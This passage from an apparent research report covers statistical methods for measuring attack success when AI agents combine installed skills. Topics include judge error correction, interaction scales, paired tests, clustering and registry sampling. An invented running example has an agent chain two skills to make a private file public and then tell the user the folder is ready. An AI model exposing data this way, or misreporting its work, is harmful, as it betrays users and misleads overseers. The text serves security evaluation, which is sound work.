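Either pattern is plausible for composed skills because two skills leave a longer record. The judge may raise false alarms because the record mentions more sensitive files, or it may miss the harmful step among the extra material. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measured jailbreak success falls as responses get longer, which they think may reflect judge error. They also report that judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error on other models.

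Testers should measure the judge's missed harms and false alarms separately in each condition, because overall accuracy doesn't show how often it makes each kind of error. In one example, the judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that it misses more harm on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

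#### Correcting the measured rate

Given the two error rates, testers can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which statisticians developed in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for the correction and its confidence interval.

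The correction works poorly for baselines near zero. Suppose the measured rate is 1.4% and the TPR is 90%. An FPR of 1% gives a corrected rate of about 0.4%, but an FPR of 2% gives about −0.7%, and a rate can't be negative. Telling those two FPRs apart would take thousands of labelled harmless trials. In a study of a different kind of AI error, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because the estimate relied on only three labels.

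Testers also need labels from every condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the same error rates for several models assumes that the judge treats those models alike. Correcting the isolated condition with labels from the composed one makes a similar assumption about the two conditions, which testers need to check.

When a judge misses most of the harm, no correction can turn its count of zero into a usable attack success rate. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, detected only about a fifth of the known problem patterns and reported no failures in one batch. The study concludes that, without independent human labels, such a zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

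#### Using logged changes instead

SCR-CapFlow largely avoids these problems by checking logged changes in its sandbox. A program can check for harm reliably if it records every way of causing the harm and can distinguish a harmful change from a legitimate one. The file example meets both conditions, since the program only has to read the private file's permissions at the end of the trial. Anthropic also uses a program to check whether attacks succeed in its browser test.

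Some harms can't be identified from the log alone. If an agent misleads a user about an investment or gives away a secret in a paraphrase, the log records only that it sent a message, so someone has to judge the content. People could label a random sample of trials from each condition without knowing which skills the agent had, so that their expectations about the combination don't affect the labels.

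### Words, tool calls and completed harm

A perfectly accurate judge can still give very different rates depending on the definition of success. Consider one invented trial in which the agent has both skills:

1. The agent writes that it will make everything in the folder available.
2. It uses skill A to list the files, including one marked private.
3. It tells skill B to make the private file readable by everyone.
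4. Skill B returns an error, and the permissions stay the same.
5. The agent tells the user that the folder is ready.

This trial counts as a success if the testers score verbal compliance, because the agent agreed and later claimed to have finished, or if they score an issued tool call. It does not count if they require a completed side effect, because nobody gained access to the file. If all 100 trials went this way, the ASR would be 100% under the first two definitions and 0% under the third.

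Existing studies use all three scoring rules. Wang and colleagues scored replies in SkillReact's control. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model issues the planted tool call with the attacker's text in it, even though the call does nothing. CAISI requires the agent to complete the attacker's task.

Compliance in words is the hardest to interpret, partly because researchers define it differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into languages with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model checked for a specific and convincing answer. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

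An issued tool call is better evidence of what the agent was willing to do, because a broken tool or a blocked action can't hide it. A completed side effect is better evidence of the damage a user would suffer. Testers can record both in every trial, along with the agent's words, and compare the conditions at each level:

| Outcome (invented rates) | Skill B alone | Skills A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
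| Agrees to open up the folder | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Issues a call to make the private file public | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| The private file becomes public | 2% | 30% | 28 points |

The agents agree about equally often in both conditions because the request sounds harmless, and they differ only in what they do. If the testers counted tool calls for the composed condition and completed changes for the isolated one, they would report 45% against 2%. That 43-point gap is larger than the gap under any single definition, and part of it would come from failed calls counted only in the composed condition.

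## Estimating the composition effect

Suppose the testers in the file example measured the attack success rate in four conditions, with the same request, scoring rule and number of attempts in each. Let $p_0$ be the rate with no skills, $p_A$ the rate with only skill A, $p_B$ the rate with only skill B, and $p_{AB}$ the rate with both. The invented rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, respectively.

How much of the 45% is a composition effect depends on what the testers would expect from two skills that don't combine. There are four common answers:

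| Expectation without a composition effect | Formula | Expected rate | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills are as risky as the worse one | $\max(p_A, p_B)$ | 30% | +15 points |
| Their increases add up | $p_A + p_B - p_0$ | 40% | +5 points |
| They are independent causes of harm | $1-\frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{1-p_0}$ | 37.8% | +7.2 points |
| Their increases multiply | $\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_0}$ | 60% | −15 points |

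### What each measure answers

The excess over the worse single skill is useful to someone who already has skill B and is thinking of installing skill A. In this example, installing A would add 15 points. That increase alone doesn't show that the skills combine, because two skills that fail in unrelated ways would also do more harm together than the worse one does alone.

The additive interaction removes the separate effects:

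$$p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0$$

Compared with no skills, skill A adds 10 points, skill B adds 20, and the two together add 35. The remaining 5 points are the interaction. The formula adds $p_0$ back because both single-skill rates include the harm that happens with no skills, so subtracting both removes it twice. A positive interaction means skill A adds more harm to an agent that has skill B (15 points) than to one that doesn't (10 points).

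The independent-causes measure corrects for overlap. Suppose skill A on its own would cause harm in a share $s_A$ of the trials that are otherwise harmless, and skill B in a share $s_B$. A trial with both skills is harmless only if nothing goes wrong for any of the three reasons:

$$(1-p_0)(1-s_A)(1-s_B) = \frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{1-p_0}$$

The right-hand side follows because $1-p_A = (1-p_0)(1-s_A)$, and likewise for B. The expected rate is 37.8% instead of 40% because some trials would fail for two reasons but count only once. This is a good benchmark for testing whether the skills do more than provide two separate ways to fail.

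On the ratio scale, skill A doubles the risk and skill B triples it, so the two together should raise it sixfold, to 60%. The observed 45% is three quarters of that, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale even though it is positive in percentage points.

### Why the scale matters

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a real example of this reversal from epidemiology. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is higher than the roughly 1.5% predicted by adding the two increases, but lower than the roughly 5.8% predicted by multiplying the risk ratios.

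Whether we compare risks by ratio or by difference can change what people should do. Clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, because asbestos added about 3.6 points to smokers' risk and only 0.6 points to non-smokers' risk. The ratios would favor non-smokers' homes, since asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by 4.7 for smokers. In the file example, a company that can remove skill A from only some of its agents should start with those that have skill B, because this would prevent 15 exposures per 100 runs, compared with 10 for agents without skill B. This is true even though skill A doubles the risk for agents without skill B and raises it by only half for agents with it.

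VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. A report that two skills "interact" therefore means little unless it states the scale.

A positive additive interaction also doesn't prove that any of the harm needed both skills. It does so only if neither skill ever prevents harm. Without that assumption, the testers need the stronger result

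$$p_{AB} > p_A + p_B$$

The invented rates fail this test because 45% is less than 50%. The assumption is doubtful for skills, because models in the SkillReact control complied less often when their context contained skills than when it contained none. DeepSeek-V4's results in SCR-CapFlow easily pass the stronger test (91.5% against 0% and 1.5%), although the scoring rule guaranteed the 0%.

### Ratios when the baseline is close to zero

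Ratios become unstable when the isolated rate is very low. In SCR-CapFlow, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 had almost the same success rates when given both skills and a neutral request (26.4% and 25.5%). With skill B alone, their rates were 0.7% and 1.3%. Adding skill A therefore multiplied GLM-5's rate by about 38 and GLM-5.1's by about 20. This twofold difference arises because GLM-5 had 5 successes with skill B alone and GLM-5.1 had 10. The absolute increases were similar, at 25.7 and 24.2 percentage points.

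The ratio has no finite value when the baseline is zero. Four of the five backends in SCR-TrustLift never installed the harmful skill without an endorsement, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a finite ratio, about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase of the five, 25 percentage points, but its ratio is infinite. Some analysts add half a success to each count to avoid dividing by zero. That gives Opus 4.6 a ratio of about 200, but adding a tenth of a success gives about 1,000, so the ratio depends mostly on the size of the adjustment.

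Percentage points don't have this problem, and the choice of which difference to use hardly matters near zero. When $p_0$ and $p_A$ are both zero, as in SCR-CapFlow, the excess over the worse skill, the additive interaction and the excess over independent causes all reduce to $p_{AB} - p_B$.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales along with the original risks. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interaction but only one gave an additive measure. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, also found that authors often leave out what readers need to judge an interaction on either scale. For skills, testers should publish the number of successes and trials in every condition, and the difference in percentage points with its confidence interval. They can add a ratio where the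 baseline is high enough to support one. The 71.8% increase reported for SCR-AuthBlur, for instance, is easier to interpret as 11.3 percentage points.

### Activation and conditional harm

A composed rate, $r = a \times q$, can rise because the agent reaches the dangerous step more often (higher $a$) or because it causes harm more often once there (higher $q$). Xie and colleagues suggest that passing a target from one skill to another raises $q$, and that an endorsement can raise both $a$ and $q$.

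The published rates give only the product of the two probabilities, $r$. Neither probability can exceed 100%, so each must be at least $r$. DeepSeek-V4's rate of 91.5% means that the model followed the path in at least 91.5% of trials, and that at least 91.5% of those trials ended in harm. GPT-5.4's rate of 4.4% hardly limits either probability.

To compare conditions, testers need a step that the agent can reach in both. An agent without skill A cannot follow a path through A and B, so its activation rate would be a structural zero. They could instead record whether the agent uses skill B on the folder that contains the private file. These invented results show two ways in which the same overall increase could arise:

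| | Reaches the step | Causes harm once there | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill A leads the agent to the file** | | | |
| Skill B alone | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Skills A and B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| **Skill A makes the agent less careful** | | | |
| Skill B alone | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Skills A and B | 50% | 60% | 30% |

In the first case, the agent handled the file just as carelessly without skill A but came across it less often. A confirmation prompt before changing permissions would help in both conditions. In the second case, something in skill A's output changes how the agent treats the file, and a developer would want to find out what. The comparison is imperfect because the trials that reach the step are not a random sample, which is also true of SkillHarm's conditional rates.

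The two-stage structure also affects the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that requires two independent stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, another raises the chance of the second to 5%, and neither changes what the other does. The overall risk is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% and 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The effects multiply, but the additive interaction is positive, at 0.04 percentage points.

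Skills could behave the same way. If skill A only makes the agent more likely to reach the file, and skill B only makes exposure more likely once it gets there, the harm from both will exceed the sum of their separate effects. The extra risk to the user is real, but testers need the log, not just the additive interaction, to show that the agent used one skill's output in the other.

### Whether composition changes invocation

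Activation starts when the agent decides to load a skill, and having more to do may change that decision. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) presents an experiment designed to test this. It uses four software tasks, in construction, testing, quality and security, each with one matching skill. The agent receives one task in the solo condition and all four in a single prompt in the composed condition. All four skills are installed in both conditions.

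For each skill, the researchers will compare how often the agent invokes it in 40 composed trials and 60 solo trials. The composed trials rotate the task order so that each task appears equally often in every position. The researchers will run the comparison on four agent programs, each with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and with GPT-6.1 Sol, for a total of eight configurations.

*Skill Roulette* is a registered report, which sets out the hypotheses and analysis before the data are collected. It has no results yet, so it is not yet known whether composition changes invocation in these agents. To show how much composition could matter, Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent invokes each of four skills independently with probability 0.6, it will invoke all four only about 13% of the time.

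They will use Boschloo's exact test, which compares proportions from two independent groups without assuming normally distributed estimates. The test ranks every possible pair of results by the p-value that Fisher's exact test would give. It then calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming both conditions share the invocation rate that makes this probability largest. With 40 composed and 60 solo trials, the test would detect a fall from 95% to 70% about 91% of the time. With ten trials in each condition, it would detect a 25-point change from 50% only 18% of the time.

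The design composes tasks and keeps the skills fixed, whereas a two-skill attack experiment composes skills and should keep the request fixed. A drop in invocation would be most relevant to requests that explicitly ask the agent to do several things. Another part of the study, which is closer to the comparison between no skills and one skill, will test whether making a skill available leads the agent to do something nobody requested, such as running the project's tests.

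Boschloo's test suits this study because each invocation rate comes from repeated runs of the same few tasks. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the results apply to those tasks and not to software tasks in general. Testers who want to generalise need many different cases, and if they run every case in both conditions, they should use a paired analysis.

### Analysing matched cases

Suppose the testers run 150 cases once with skill B alone and once with both skills, with these invented results:

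| | Harm with A and B | No harm with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm with B alone** | 3 cases | 2 cases |
| **No harm with B alone** | 40 cases | 105 cases |

The rate is 43/150 (28.7%) with both skills and 5/150 (3.3%) with skill B alone, a difference of 25.3 points. To find its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of cases to another, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference in each case. Here that difference is +1 in 40 cases, −1 in two and 0 in the rest. If $b$ is the number of cases that were harmful only with both skills, $c$ the number that were harmful only with skill B, and $n$ the total,

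$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 18 to 33 points. If the testers treated the paired conditions as separate samples, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

Pairing usually helps more than this. In Miller's example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The reduction depends on how much the same cases tend to be hard in both conditions, and it could only be small here because just five cases were harmful in the isolated condition. Even if all five had also been harmful with both skills, the standard error would have fallen only to about 3.6 points. When the baseline is near zero, the main benefit of pairing is that easier cases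 in one condition can't explain the difference.

McNemar's exact test checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The 108 cases with the same outcome in both conditions say nothing about which condition is worse, so the test uses only the 42 that changed. If skill A made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The two-sided p-value is

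$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

unless this exceeds 1, in which case $p$ is 1. With $b = 40$ and $c = 2$ it is about 4 in 10 billion. The test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six changed cases, because five that all go the same way give 6.25%.

The same approach works for the additive interaction. For each case, the testers take the outcome with both skills, subtract the outcome with each skill alone, and add the outcome with neither. The average of these values is the interaction, and their spread gives its standard error.

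### Repeated trials and related cases

Runs of the same case may not be independent, so testers should average the runs within each case and calculate the standard error from the case averages. Miller warns against treating pooled answers as independent observations.

GPT-5.4's results in SCR-CapFlow show how much this can matter. It succeeded in 9 of 750 trials with skill B alone and 33 of 750 with both skills and a neutral request, an increase of 3.2 percentage points. If all the trials were independent, the standard error would be about 0.85 points and the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the five runs of each case always agreed, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and the 95% interval would include zero. Accounting for the pairing would probably reduce both standard errors slightly. Estimating the actual standard error requires the results for each case.

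The design effect measures the loss of information. With $m$ runs per case and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same case, the variance is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five runs per case give a factor of 3, so 750 trials are worth about 250 independent ones.

Different cases can also be related, for example if they share a template or a pair of skills. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared templates on scores from sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score from one draw to another was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were barely different in width for the ten-template sets, and contained the true score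 only 51% of the time.

The penalty depends on how alike the related cases are. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, taking 40 tasks from two code repositories instead of sampling them at random raised the standard deviation by only about 25%. Nobody seems to have published the correlation between cases that share a skill pair. If harm depends mostly on which two skills the agent has, the penalty for 150 cases built from 15 pairs would be closer to that for the mathematics templates.

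Clustered standard errors account for related cases by treating each group as one unit. On three ordinary evaluations, Miller found they were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the uncorrected ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item, but the figure came from reading comprehension questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

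Analysts can instead use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the data at random to see how much the result varies. They have to redraw whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* redraws whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together. Xie and colleagues plot bootstrap intervals for SCR-CapFlow, but these account for clustering only if the bootstrap redrew whole cases.

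Neither method works well with very few groups. In Qiu's tests, a bootstrap that redrew whole repositories produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals to account for the correlation estimated from earlier results raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems. The same correction failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%. Testers who report attack success rates over many attempts therefore can't assume that an adjustment designed for single attempts will work.

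### Small samples and separate backends

The intervals so far assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this assumption usually makes error bars too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest near zero. If harm occurs in none of 150 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the testers were certain that it never happens. If harm occurs in 5 of the 150, the formula gives an interval of 0.5% to 6.2%, while an exact binomial interval runs from 1.1% to 7.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods and provide code for the Bayesian ones.

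Exact tests also have to account for repeated trials of the same case. Testers can still apply the coin-toss reasoning if they count each case once, according to which condition had more successes. For example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in nine SCR-CapFlow trials with skill B alone and in none with both skills and a neutral request. The p-value is 50% if the nine successes came from two cases, but 0.4% if they came from nine, which would be good evidence that adding skill A made Opus 4.5 safer.

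Each backend needs its own estimate and interval, because skill A may increase harm on one and reduce it on another. VanderWeele and Knol call this a crossover interaction, and unlike other interactions, it doesn't depend on the scale. A simple test for two groups is to calculate a 90% interval for the effect in each and check whether one interval is entirely above zero and the other entirely below it. For SCR-CapFlow, the increase on DeepSeek-V4 is clear, so there is a crossover only if the decrease on Opus 4.5 is real.

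Testing many backends also makes false positives more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. Dividing the threshold by nine, to about 0.6%, keeps that chance below 5%. The increases for DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.5 would easily meet this stricter threshold, while the result for GPT-5.4 would again depend on the clustering.

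### How many cases to run

Interactions take far more data to detect than simple differences. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent cases needed, which for one trial per case becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest effect the testers want to detect, and $V$ is the variance of the quantity they calculate for each case. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

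Take the rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% again. A single outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If outcomes in different conditions are uncorrelated, the difference between both skills and skill B alone has a variance of 0.2475 + 0.21, or 0.4575. Detecting that 15-point difference takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4575}{0.15^2} \approx 160 \text{ cases}$$

The additive interaction uses all four outcomes, so its variance is 0.7075, and the effect is only 5 points:

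$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.7075}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}200 \text{ cases}$$

That means nearly 9,000 trials on each backend. Agreement between conditions about which cases are hard would reduce the number somewhat.

Running each case more times reduces the variance of a score only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. Adding new cases has no such limit, so it is usually the better use of a fixed budget.

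Lower baselines reduce the required number of cases much further. If the harm never occurred with no skills or with skill A alone, and occurred in 1% of trials with skill B and 6% with both, the interaction would still be 5 points, but its variance would be only about 0.066, so the testers would need roughly 210 cases instead of 2,200. If they choose cases for their low measured baselines, they need to run fresh trials in every condition for the analysis. Some of those baselines will be low by luck, and reusing the same trials would make the composition effect look too large.

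## Choosing which combinations to test, and testing longer chains

The sample sizes so far apply to one pair of skills, and a registry contains far more pairs than anyone could test that thoroughly. The 651 ClawHub skills that passed Wang and colleagues' scanner form

$$\binom{651}{2} = \frac{651 \times 650}{2} = 211{,}575 \text{ pairs}$$

Five composed trials of each pair would take 1,057,875 runs per model, not counting baselines. Even then, a pair with an ASR of 30% would show no harm in any of its five trials about one time in six.

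In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with pairs of skills that do the same job. Their 6,368 runs cost about $5,550 and took 542 hours of agent time, or roughly 87 cents and five minutes each. At those rates, the million composed trials would cost about $920,000 and take ten years of agent time, though many agents could run at once.

### Which baselines pairs can share

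Giving every pair its own no-skill and single-skill conditions would take four times as many runs as testing only the pairs. Testers can avoid some of these extra runs when several pairs use the same cases, because they can reuse results. The rate for skill B alone on the folder request is the same whether they later combine B with skill A or with another file-listing skill. Testing ten file-listing skills with ten permission skills on the same cases requires 100 paired conditions, but only 20 single-skill conditions and one no-skill condition, for a total of 121 conditions instead of 400.

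Testers can't reuse single-skill runs when the task changes. Combining skill B with a calendar skill, for example, calls for a request about meetings, so B's rate on the folder request can't serve as the baseline. The testers have to rerun skill B alone and the no-skill condition with the new request. Yan and colleagues wrote a separate request and starting folder for each of their 312 pairs, so every pair needed its own single-skill runs. Lee and colleagues plan an experiment in which the composed prompt joins the four solo tasks, so the study's existing solo trials can serve as the comparison.

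Sharing also links the errors, so if skill B happens to do little harm in its shared trials, the composition effect will look too large in all ten of its pairs. A common rule for comparing $k$ treatments with one control is to give the control about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many trials as each treatment. Here, that means about three times as many trials for skill B alone as for each pair.

Testers who want an average across pairs, rather than a rate for each pair, can also use fewer repeats. Yan and colleagues usually ran each pair once per model and condition. They repeated some runs and found a correlation of 0.78 between repeats in whether the agent used the installed skill. By the design effect formula, five runs of a pair would give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs. Harmful outcomes may vary more between repeats than skill use does, so testers should check their correlation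 in a pilot.

### What a registry scan measures

A cheap scan can narrow the search before any agent runs. Wang and colleagues used SkillReact to do this for ClawHub:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entries the researchers tried to download | 5,128 | |
| Skills collected | 1,520 | 30% of entries |
| Skills that passed the scanner alone | 651 | 42.8% of skills |
| Pairs of those skills | 211,575 | |
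| Pairs flagged for their combined capabilities | 47,075 | 22.25% of pairs |
| Matches between a flagged pair and a forbidden pattern | 78,878 | |
| Matches audited | 200 | |
| Matches upheld by the auditor | 39 | 18.2% after weighting |

Matches outnumber flagged pairs because one pair can match several of the ten patterns. Many matches are false alarms. For example, a manifest containing the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that the skill handles credentials.

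The 22.25% figure has a 95% interval of 20.0% to 24.6%, about 13 times as wide as it would be if the pairs were independent. Wang and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling skills instead of pairs. This is the right approach because each skill appears in 650 pairs, so a single misread manifest can produce hundreds of false alarms.

To estimate how many matches were real, the researchers sampled 20 for each pattern. Two language models assessed each sampled match, and a human auditor then decided whether the skills really had the capabilities and whether the risk was plausible. After weighting each pattern by its share of all matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% were real, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. The most common pattern, file reading combined with network access, accounts for 43% of all matches. The auditor upheld two of its 20, and upholding one more would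 have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points.

Neither percentage is an attack success rate, because no agent ran at any stage. The 22.25% is a share of pairs, and the 18.2% is a share of matches that a person found plausible after reading the evidence. A pair the auditor upheld might cause harm in most trials or in none, perhaps because few requests involve both skills. Wang and colleagues describe the 22.25% as "a candidate rate, not an exploit prevalence rate".

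Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that 4.05% of pairs carry a real risk, but this is valid only if a pair's matches tend to be all real or all false. Without that assumption, the 18.2% implies only that at most 6.78% of pairs do.

These figures also leave out the dangerous pairs that the scanner missed, because nobody audited the 164,500 unflagged pairs. The audit measures how often a flagged pair is a real risk, but not what share of the real risks the scanner finds. The pairs exclude the 869 skills that failed the scan on their own, yet more than four fifths of the pairs a user could form from the 1,520 skills include at least one of those 869.

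Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 18.2% depends on a single auditor, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the auditor never overruled them in those cases. The models may have been right every time, or their agreement may have influenced the auditor. Of the 39 upheld matches, 23 came from the 41 on which the models disagreed, so more than half depend on one person's judgment about which model was right.

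The researchers recommend adding a second auditor and recording human decisions before revealing the models' verdicts. Yan and colleagues did both when they checked whether two skills do the same job. Their two raters independently labelled 100 random pairs, with an agreement of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a similar figure for SkillReact, readers could judge how much the 18.2% might change with a different auditor.

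### Hand-picked pairs

An ASR measured on hand-picked pairs applies only to those pairs. Suppose a registry has 1,000 pairs, of which ten cause harm in 60% of trials and the rest in 1%. Testers who test only the ten worst pairs will report an ASR of 60%, while a random sample of pairs would average about 1.6%, the rate for the registry as a whole.

The 13 pairs behind Haiku's 39 out of 39 result all included the same note-taking skill and matched the same pattern, which covers 797 of the 47,075 flagged pairs. The auditor upheld only two of the 20 sampled matches for that pattern. When Wang and colleagues tested Haiku in a simpler agent set-up, on pairs with short manifests and other patterns, it issued no forbidden commands in 24 trials. The difference can't be attributed to the pairs alone because several things changed at once, but the second result rules out treating 39 out of 39 as typical.

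SCR-CapFlow has a similar limit. Xie and colleagues built its 150 cases to study one mechanism, so the 33.6% average applies to scenarios of that kind and doesn't estimate how often two skills from a registry would cause harm together.

### Sampling a registry or ordinary use

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand behind an ASR over a stated distribution of attack goals. Testers who want to generalise across skills also need a distribution over pairs:

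$$\alpha = \sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the probability of harm with pair $j$, and $w_j$ is that pair's weight. The weights sum to 1. For a claim about a registry, every pair has the same weight. For a claim about ordinary use, a pair's weight should reflect how often people have both skills installed and make requests that could involve them. Replacing $\alpha_j$ with the composition effect for pair $j$ gives the average composition effect.

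A registry estimate doesn't require testing every pair. Testers could sample 200 of SkillReact's flagged pairs and 200 of the unflagged ones at random. If the ASR were 6% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, the estimate for all pairs would be

$$0.2225 \times 6\% + 0.7775 \times 0.5\% \approx 1.7\%$$

The unweighted average of the two groups, 3.25%, would be too high because flagged pairs make up half of the sample but less than a quarter of the registry. Five trials of each pair in four conditions would take 8,000 runs and cost about $7,000 at Yan and colleagues' prices.

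A sample of this size would give a reasonable average but could miss rare dangers. Even if none of the 200 sampled unflagged pairs were dangerous, the rule of three implies that up to 1.5% of all unflagged pairs, or about 2,500, could be.

Ordinary use is harder to sample because testers need to know which skills people have installed. Yan and colleagues used 20,947 public code repositories to reconstruct 5,106 lists of skills that an agent would load together. They drew a random sample of pairs and weighted the results to represent the full set. About 23.5% of installed skills had another skill in the same list that did the same job, while 63.7% had an equivalent by another author that a user could add. A rate based on possible combinations can therefore be very different from one based on combinations already in use.

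These lists are incomplete, since public repositories rarely show the skills in developers' personal folders. They also don't show what people ask their agents to do. Yan and colleagues wrote each request to suit one of the skills, which is sensible for studying conflicts but would overstate how often a skill matters in ordinary sessions. A claim about ordinary use would also need a sample of real requests, perhaps from an agent provider's logs.

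The test environment can undo some of the benefit of random sampling. Yan and colleagues could test only skills that run offline, which ruled out about half of the candidates. A security study with the same restriction would exclude many of the skills that matter most, because the harm often involves sending data out. In SkillReact's collection, 70.5% of skills showed signs of outbound network access.

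Mock environments limit the conclusions even when every sampled skill runs. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leave out the variety of a real registry, the security policies of real agent software and the noise of everyday operation. A confirmation prompt or a list of permitted websites could stop an attack that succeeds in the sandbox. A real folder with thousands of badly labelled files might make accidental exposure more likely. A sandbox ASR can therefore overestimate or underestimate harm in ordinary use.

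### Chains of three or more skills

Adding a third skill increases both the number of combinations and the number of conditions per combination. The 651 skills form about 46 million sets of three. Each set of $k$ skills has $2^k$ subsets, including the one with no skills, so testing every subset takes 8 conditions for three skills and 16 for four.

Suppose the agent in the file example gains skill C, which turns a list of files into a plan for sharing them. With all eight conditions, testers can calculate the part of the additive effect that appears only when all three skills are present:

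$$p_{ABC}-p_{AB}-p_{AC}-p_{BC}+p_A+p_B+p_C-p_0$$

This calculation needs every one of the eight rates. Pairwise tests alone would miss a failure that occurs only with all three skills.

SkillReact's current scan cannot find such failures either. Each of its ten patterns contains a forbidden combination of two capabilities, so if three skills together complete a pattern, one skill or one pair among them already completes it. To find failures that appear only with three skills, the scanner would need patterns in which no pair of capabilities is forbidden by itself.

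#### Leaving out one skill at a time

A leave-one-out design tests the full set of skills, then retests it with each skill removed in turn. This takes $k+1$ conditions for $k$ skills, so three skills need four conditions. The invented rates below show why this may not be enough. The first four rows are the leave-one-out conditions, and the last is an extra isolated condition.

| Skills installed | B is enough alone | B needs A or C | All three are needed |
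|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B and C | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| A and B | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| A and C | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B alone | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out results identify the case where all three skills are needed. The other two cases give identical results, although only one of them involves a composition effect. Removing skill A makes no difference when skill C can do the same job, so the testers might wrongly conclude that A is harmless. Running B alone distinguishes those two cases.

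*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used a leave-one-out design on a robot system that succeeded in 47% of 100 test episodes. Removing each of four groups of components in turn lowered the success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. As the paper notes, the gain from a component can depend on which others are present, so removing all four groups together wouldn't necessarily lower the rate by 33 points, the sum of the separate reductions.

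Testing only a balanced half of the subsets also saves runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) started with eight of the 16 combinations of four agent components: none, all four, and the six pairs. This design separates each component's average effect from interactions between two components. It would be a poor choice for studying skill composition because it never tests a skill alone and can't separate the interaction between skills A and B from the one between C and D.

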